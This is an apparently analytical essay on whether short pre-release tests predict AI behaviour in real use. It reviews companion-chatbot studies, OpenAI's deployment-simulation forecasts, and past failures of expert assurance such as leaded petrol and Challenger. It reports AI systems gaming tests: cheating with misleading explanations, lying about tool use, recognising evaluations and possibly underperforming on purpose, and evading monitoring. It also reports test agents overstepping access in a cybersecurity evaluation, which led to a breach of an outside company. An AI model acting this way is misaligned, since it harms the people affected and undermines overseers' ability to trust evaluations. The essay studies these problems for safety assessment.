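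*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the more alarming claims about companions. However, with around 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

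Larger short trials can detect smaller changes. In the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people spent three weeks either without a chatbot or discussing personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they didn't spend less time with other people. So a model like the withdrawn GPT-4o might do slow damage even if no single reply is alarming. However, the difference was small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory.

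Some evidence also suggests that repeated exposure matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a single exposure to an AI that sought a relationship with the user had no detectable effect a month later. But the odds that participants would take the time to say goodbye to their AI were twice as high after a month of exposure as after one session. The two figures come from separate studies, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra exposure caused the difference.

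*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, one of two projects that followed people for about a year, covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. It reports that increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

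*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who stayed heavily engaged tended to report lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. The associations were weak. The study also measured time with others and final well-being in the same survey, so low well-being could instead have led people to spend less time with others.

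The missing participants are a bigger problem. Nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on the site that recruited them, and people who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to complete the second survey. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully recover what happened to the people who left. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

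A November 2026 experiment avoided some of the waiting by taking AI away from people who had already used it for some time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and two weeks after the experiment ended the difference was 0.16.

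The reduction was larger among people who had had their accounts for longer, but did not depend on hours of daily use. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks also felt more competent and independent than the others, but only at the follow-up. A study that ended after the two weeks would have missed this difference.

This is better evidence than the year-long surveys that everyday use has social effects, and no test of a model's answers could have found them. It doesn't show serious harm, because the effects were small and emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, and 183 of them didn't complete the follow-up. People who opened accounts early may also differ from later users in other ways, so the result for long-term users doesn't prove that loneliness builds up. The method also misses people who had already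 quit and harms that persist after people stop using AI.

### Bringing slow harms into the tests

Developers can test for some gradual problems before release. In a paper dated November 13, 2026, Anthropic recommended judging whole conversations instead of single replies. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, but is gradually preparing a romance scam through questions that each look harmless. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

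Testing with simulated users should catch problems that build up over 20 messages. It will be much less useful for problems that build up over months, because much of the change happens in the person. Such tests can show that a model becomes more flattering as a conversation goes on, but they can't show whether a real user becomes lonelier. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and want human evidence for any claim about effects on people.

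Evidence from use is expensive, and waiting for it could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that how much is needed should depend on what the developer claims. A tool for one isolated task doesn't need a long study, but a product meant as a personal adviser should come with some account of sustained use. Developers could try reversible safeguards while they collect more evidence. This is sensible but harder to apply to a general assistant like ChatGPT, which the same person may use for both spreadsheets and marital advice.

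Long studies are also less likely to be outdated when they finish if researchers study features that outlast any one model. Li and colleagues suggest changing one response policy or memory setting and keeping the rest the same, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with sycophancy.

### Harm before release

Waiting for data from use is safe only if the model can't do much harm before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that powerful models can. Crash tests work for cars because the main danger comes when customers drive them. But even without a public release, a thief could steal a powerful AI model from its developer, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals during training or internal work.

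The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was harm of this kind. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that OpenAI's models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it. The models harmed an outside company during testing, which is supposed to come before any exposure. Anthropic has also had incidents. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need that access.

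Some harms also can't be undone. A rule that stops the release after one serious failure limits the damage only if withdrawing the model ends it, so the rule is reasonable for abusive replies but would not stop an epidemic. METR notes that if someone steals a model, ending public access doesn't remove the danger. Information is also hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the method. No harm came of that, but instructions for making a pathogen could spread in the same way.

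Supporters of staged release can partly answer this by starting earlier and treating internal use as a stage with its own limits, monitoring and stopping rule, as happened with the long-horizon model. The tests need limits too, such as a sandbox strong enough to contain the model. METR similarly recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do, secure it against theft, and test it for dangerous abilities before most employees can use it.

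For irreversible harms, though, the decision has to rest on evidence from before the harm, so data from use cannot be the only evidence. METR criticises the reliance on pre-release tests but still considers them probably necessary. Data from use can still help with irreversible harms if developers study near misses. When the scanner blocked the long-horizon model's credential, OpenAI learned something about the model without anyone being harmed. But it learned this because the scanner worked and the model wrote down what it was doing. A model that evaded the monitoring would leave no near misses to study.

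## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use

If a harm can't be undone, the decision to release a model has to rest on tests, which are only useful if the model behaves in much the same way in real use. Defenders of short tests assume that it mostly does, while people who want data from real use doubt it. OpenAI has begun to measure this directly by forecasting its models' behaviour from tests and comparing the forecasts with what the models did with real users.

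### Forecasting from old conversations

Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour don't show how often it happens in ordinary traffic. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating that rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take real conversations. The researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove details that identify the users, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
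2. Generate a new reply. The unreleased model answers that last message, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour. Software searches the replies for problems that OpenAI doesn't track yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list.
4. Estimate the rates and freeze the method. A second model marks every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and the marking instructions stay fixed from then on.
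5. Compare after release. The same marking model, with the same instructions, marks real replies from the released model.

Unlike a forecast fixed in advance, an ordinary test score includes no prediction about real use, so nobody can compare it with what happens and find it wrong.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly describe everyday chat.

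### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts were usually right about whether a problem would get better or worse. Among types of content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right (54%), hardly better than chance.

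That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because neither the old nor the new model produced any extremist content on them. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, the one release whose outcomes the researchers hadn't seen when they made their forecasts.

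Predicting the actual rate is harder. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming no change since GPT-5.2. The data did not support this (p = 0.66, so a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two times in three). Many rates had barely changed, which made the no-change assumption hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

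The table gives six of the 20 behaviours, chosen to show the best and worst forecasts. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
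| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI did well to forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, which is also too low but much closer. The forecast for emotional reliance, one of the slow harms that OpenAI had already found hard to test in GPT-5, was only a third of the true rate.

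To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations inside the test software. The model still misbehaved at different rates than it had in the product, so the software caused most of the largest errors, and changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed the main mismatch they suspected, which is encouraging, but only another round of frozen forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

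Only the first of the team's two sets of forecasts came early enough to inform the release of GPT-5.4. The team registered that set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and it was not significantly better than either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered a revised set on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts could not have been fitted to the results.

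### Agents, rare failures and outsiders

Everyday chat is the easiest use to reproduce in a test. An agent's work on a programming task is harder to reproduce, because the agent may use its tools hundreds of times, and what it does next depends on the files and websites it finds. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to forecast harm, because the model might cause that harm during the test. Instead, a second language model imitates the tools, using a copy of the code and records of how real tools responded.

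The researchers tested how convincing the simulated sessions were by showing another model a real session and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation used only the basic imitation. When the simulation had all the extra help, the model picked it 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

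The rule of three applies to simulated conversations too, so even a million without a failure can't rule out a rare catastrophe. Simulations based on old conversations also cover only what people asked older models to do. A model with a new ability will attract new requests that these simulations can't include.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests forecasts made instead from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outside group could use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot, but would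 learn little from it about an agent.

### Models that recognise a test

Deployment simulation also addresses evaluation awareness, which is when a model detects that it is being tested. If this changes the model's behaviour, the test results may not reflect how it behaves with customers.

Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers showed nine models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. All the models guessed "test" too often.

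A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted during a task. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2. When asked, the model correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests. In 26.8% of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, it wrote unprompted in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

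The rate at which models recognise tests seems to be rising. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's audits examine a model's internal states as well as its words, and count the transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share at 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Hobbhahn and Anthropic used different methods, so their figures don't form one series. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several leading Chinese models can also detect tests.

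cheema's complaint is that Anthropic publishes how often awareness affects a choice but says almost nothing about which way. A reader who learns that it affected 43% of transcripts can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 is safer than it looked or more dangerous.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested also misses some cases of test awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being in a test, so anyone monitoring only their output would miss any awareness they acted on. Kumari writes that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic worries in particular about models that notice a test of a dangerous ability and deliberately underperform, for instance to improve their chances of release or to face less monitoring.

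Basing tests on real conversations can partly prevent models from recognising them as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models can still recognise simulated agent tasks, for example when two tool responses contradict each other. Newer models notice such contradictions more easily, so they may recognise a simulation that earlier models treated as real.

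### Worse in the test than in use

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reported that a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. OpenAI's study of November 3, 2026 found the opposite gap, with models behaving worse in tests than in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test measures whether an agent respects a warning it meets partway through a long task. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

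The models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their understanding of the test's aim mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). The lower rate makes sense because an agent should ignore an instruction it suspects was planted, and a warning can look very much like one.

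Harder runs might have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures in those figures, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them that the run was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct aim raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong aim lowered it. The study covers only six models from one company, and the researchers could match test cases with real ones only roughly, but the experiment is good evidence that what a model takes the aim to be affects its behaviour.

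*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its limits.

Training can make a model behave badly specifically when it expects to be graded. In August 2026 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on the most exploitable practice tasks they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks, but in ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the normal version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help with such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. This behaviour would not have shown up in tests with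 no sign of a grade, and an obvious grader would have made it look more common than it would be for ordinary users.

Even a model that believes a test is real use may behave differently once deployed, because the software or instructions around it are different. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch". The test involved in the Hugging Face breach left out ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. OpenAI later calculated that these protections would make its models over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure during cybersecurity evaluations, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026).

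### A model that cheats less when told

Eight days after OpenAI's study, an independent researcher published a small experiment with the opposite result, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

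The finding is tentative, as peralice stresses, because it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task. It also conflicts less with OpenAI's study than it first seems to. Hsu and Arnesen found no effect from saying only that a run was an evaluation, whereas peralice's line also strongly hinted at what the benchmark measured. In both experiments, models may have been responding to what they took the test's aim to be.

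Fable 5.2 had looked unusually honest before this. It cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The model also cheated on a separate task with known loopholes.

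### Why errors in both directions matter

Developers can't assume that test scores are cautious estimates or correct them all by the same amount, because the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use varies in size and may vary in direction. In OpenAI's test alone, the correction ranged from about 10 to 37 points, so a model that respected 60% of warnings in the test might respect anywhere from 70% to 97% in use. For a model like Fable 5.2, the correction might have the opposite sign, in which case the score would overstate how safely the model behaves in use.

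Errors like these can also distort comparisons between models. With the extra line in the prompt, the cheating rate fell by 87%, from 53% for Fable 5.1 to 7% for Fable 5.2. Without the line, it fell by 40%, from 57% to 34%. A developer that relied on tests the models recognised would therefore report more than twice as much improvement.

People who know that tests can make a model look worse than it is also have a respectable reason to dismiss any bad result. OpenAI's hundredfold estimate may be right about ChatGPT, for example, but Hugging Face suffered a real breach during a test that ran without ChatGPT's protections. In safety-case terms, evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater, which means the score may be accurate and still not support a claim about use. Developers should have to address this problem whether the score is good or bad.

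In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. OpenAI also built tests from real incidents involving its long-running model, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Test scores therefore seem fairly good for identifying the safer of two similar models, but much worse for predicting how often either will misbehave.

### From a biology score to a laboratory

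A model can also do well on tests of dangerous knowledge without being much help to a person at a laboratory bench. GPT-5 beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests that such a model would help a beginner do the work but doesn't establish it.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested this kind of inference with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or about four people and five people in groups of roughly equal size. The models may have known a great deal of biology, but access to them didn't noticeably help novices complete the task.

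The trial is much better evidence than any quiz of how much AI helps in practice, but it is weaker than the headline result suggests. So few people finished in either group that the true difference could be anything from about 9 points in favour of working without AI to about 6 points in favour of having it, and 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, the group that a stricter threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2 is concerned with.

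The models are also old by now. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card on a later exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. These are opinions and estimates, and participants can easily overrate a tool they have just used. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the February result as a finding about current models.

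### What would settle the question

Developers could settle much of this by repeating OpenAI's forecasts under stricter conditions. Before a release, the developer would list the behaviours its assurance depends on and give an outside body a forecast rate for each, along with the largest error it considers acceptable. After the release, the outside body would apply the same marking instructions to a random sample of real use, including use of agents and use by the company's own staff, and publish every comparison with the forecasts. It would also publish how accurate a forecast of no change would have been.

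If such forecasts stayed within about a factor of two of the observed rates over several releases and more than one company, short tests would deserve a good deal of trust for common kinds of misbehaviour. If 21-fold errors kept appearing, developers would have to stop making claims about rates and use the tests only to rank models.

The same exercise should measure the gap between tests and use separately for each new model, because Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded so differently to one line of text. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track this gap. Outsiders can also do part of the measuring. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. If the developers had published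 forecasts for those two behaviours, Zhang could have checked them.

The equivalent for laboratory help is a larger trial with a current model, in which the researchers predict the result from the model's test scores before they begin.

Rare failures are again the difficulty. To measure a rate to within about 20%, researchers need to find roughly 100 cases. At 35 cases per 100,000 replies, that takes about 290,000 replies, which is less than the sample OpenAI used for GPT-5.4. At one case per million, it takes 100 million replies, all of which need marking. Nobody would be willing to wait for even one catastrophe, so researchers would have to score forecasts of near misses instead, and then argue that a method that predicts near misses well also predicts catastrophes.

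## What past failures of expert assurance have in common

Experts in other fields have also had to approve technologies after limited tests, and some of their assurances were badly wrong. Five well-documented cases are leaded petrol, the drugs thalidomide and rofecoxib (which Merck sold as Vioxx), the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX.

| Case | Main evidence of safety | What it left out | When the harm became clear |
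|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 134 men with about two years' exposure | Children | 1979, 53 years after the assurance |
| Thalidomide | Animals survived very large doses | Unborn babies | 1961, four years after sales began |
| Rofecoxib | Trials lasting months | A long comparison with a placebo | 2004, five years after approval |
| Challenger | 24 shuttle flights without a loss | A launch in near-freezing weather | 1986, five years after the first flight |
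| 737 MAX | Simulator and flight tests | Crews facing every alarm at once | 2018–19, within about two years of certification |

### Leaded petrol

Petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which made engines more efficient, went on sale in the United States in February 1923. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 after several workers died making and mixing the concentrated liquid. The Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, then asked seven medical and scientific authorities to assess the danger to the public, by January 1 if possible.

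*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (US Public Health Service, 1926) describes a very careful study of leaded petrol. The investigators had six months, which was too short to expose people to the fuel and wait for results, so they found people in Dayton and Cincinnati who were already using it. Doctors examined 77 drivers and 57 garage workers and fuel handlers who used leaded petrol, and compared them with 57 similar men who didn't. They also examined 61 men from factories with a known lead hazard, to check that their methods could detect lead poisoning. Only the doctor who took each man's work history knew which group the man was in.

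The men had typically used leaded petrol for about two years, and the doctors found no clear sign of poisoning. The drivers excreted no more lead than drivers who used ordinary petrol. The garage workers excreted more than their comparison group, and changes in their blood cells suggested their bodies were beginning to store lead, though far less than the factory workers' bodies were. Local doctors, health officers and labour leaders knew of no confirmed case of harm from using the fuel.

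In January 1926 the Surgeon General's committee (1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people over a fairly short time, and it warned that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

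By the rule of three, finding no poisoning among 134 men still allows a rate as high as about 1 in 45. The study's main weakness was that every subject was an employed adult man, and a larger study of the same kind would have shared it. The study also looked for clinical poisoning, but the most widespread harm turned out to be a small loss of ability in children with no symptoms.

Some scientists had seen the danger. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", and three years later he worked on the committee's lead measurements. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that in April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

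American consumption of tetraethyl lead rose from about 1 million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956. No state adopted the regulations the Public Health Service had proposed, though the manufacturers agreed to follow them voluntarily. In 1958 the Ethyl Corporation asked the Surgeon General for advice on raising the maximum amount of lead in petrol by a third, and five outside experts met for two days to consider the request. According to the US Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), they found it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies the 1926 committee had asked for. They said the lack of medical data made a conclusive answer impossible, and noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit of lead absorption. They still accepted a gradual increase, because the available data didn't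 indicate a significantly greater hazard. Ethyl and DuPont, which made the additive, had presented much of that data.

In the 1970s, US health officials were concerned about a child's blood lead only if it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre, roughly the level at which symptoms appear. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes how Herbert Needleman and colleagues showed in 1979 that this was far too high. Among children without symptoms, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse at school. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there had been no convincing evidence of lower IQ at such exposures before then. By that time, almost every young child in America had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in their blood. US authorities now intervene at 3.5, according to *Environmental lead risk in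 the 21st century*.

Regulators had begun to act a few years before Needleman's study. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe how they drafted the first American health-based limit on lead in petrol, which dates from December 1973. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021).

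McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high lead exposure as young children. They estimate the total loss at about 824 million IQ points as of 2015, or roughly 2.6 points per American. Children also took in lead from sources such as old paint, so petrol may not account for the whole loss. A doctor examining one child could not have detected a loss of 2.6 points, however long the examination lasted.

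### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Animals survived very large doses, which made the drug look much safer than the barbiturates it competed with. Its British distributor advertised it as completely safe for pregnant women, although Grünenthal hadn't tested it on pregnant animals. The standard tests might have missed the danger anyway, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than humans.

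In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal that he suspected its drug thalidomide of causing the severe limb deformities he was seeing in newborns. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. By then it had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. Thalidomide does its damage during a few weeks of early pregnancy and the result is visible at birth, so careful records of a few dozen women who took it in those weeks would probably have revealed the problem within a year.

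In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed an application to sell thalidomide in 1960. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. When she read that long-term users in Britain had developed nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She hadn't predicted the deformities, but she could withhold approval until the company answered her satisfactorily, which it never did. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the country, where the company had given doctors samples to try on patients.

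### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib had the opposite problem. A fairly short trial revealed the danger, but experts found a reassuring explanation. The FDA approved the drug in 1999. Merck then ran the VIGOR trial, which compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to see whether it caused fewer stomach problems. It did, but over a median of nine months, 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

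The higher rate of heart attacks in the rofecoxib group could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which. Merck favoured the second explanation, but to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial report, published in 2000, left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, which made the difference look smaller than it was. The *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out the omission in 2005.

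The APPROVe trial, designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, gave 2,586 people either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The company stressed that the difference appeared only after 18 months, but later analysis couldn't rule out an earlier effect. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

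A longer trial did settle whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. But a comparison with a placebo could have started in 2000, when the VIGOR results pointed to that risk, and Merck ran no large trial designed mainly to test for it.

### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Because none of those flights had ended in disaster, NASA had gradually come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

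The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and his appendix to its report examined how NASA judged the shuttle's reliability. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly three centuries and expect to lose only one. Feynman also objected to NASA's claim that an O-ring had a safety factor of three because it had burned only a third of the way through. The O-ring wasn't supposed to burn at all, so the damage was evidence that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

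The shuttle's first 24 flights could hardly settle the dispute. The probability that all of them would end safely was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight favoured the engineers by a factor of 1,000.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold made the O-rings stiff. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The commission found that the people who made the final decision never learned of the original recommendation. The engineers' evidence was also less convincing than it could have been, because they had looked mainly at flights with damage, and the full record showed a much clearer link between cold and damage. All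 three earlier launches below 61°F (16°C) had shown damage, compared with only four of the 21 at or above that temperature, and Challenger launched at 36°F (2°C).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017.

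Certification relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to respond within about four seconds. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off, so the test pilots had a much easier task than the crews who crashed. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't share this with the FAA, according to the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development without properly updating the safety analysis.

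Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing another 157 people.

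The FAA had some reason to expect few crashes in the months before the fix, because most of the aircraft in its estimate had yet to be built. But its confidence about those months depended on pilots following the procedure, and the first crash had already cast doubt on how pilots would respond.

### How the assurances failed

Leaded petrol is the only case in which the testers clearly stopped before the harm appeared. Thalidomide's effects were visible within months, the VIGOR trial had already shown extra heart attacks, and Thiokol's engineers had been finding damaged seals for years. Running the same tests for more weeks would have helped in some of these cases, but usually less than testing the right people or following up an existing result.

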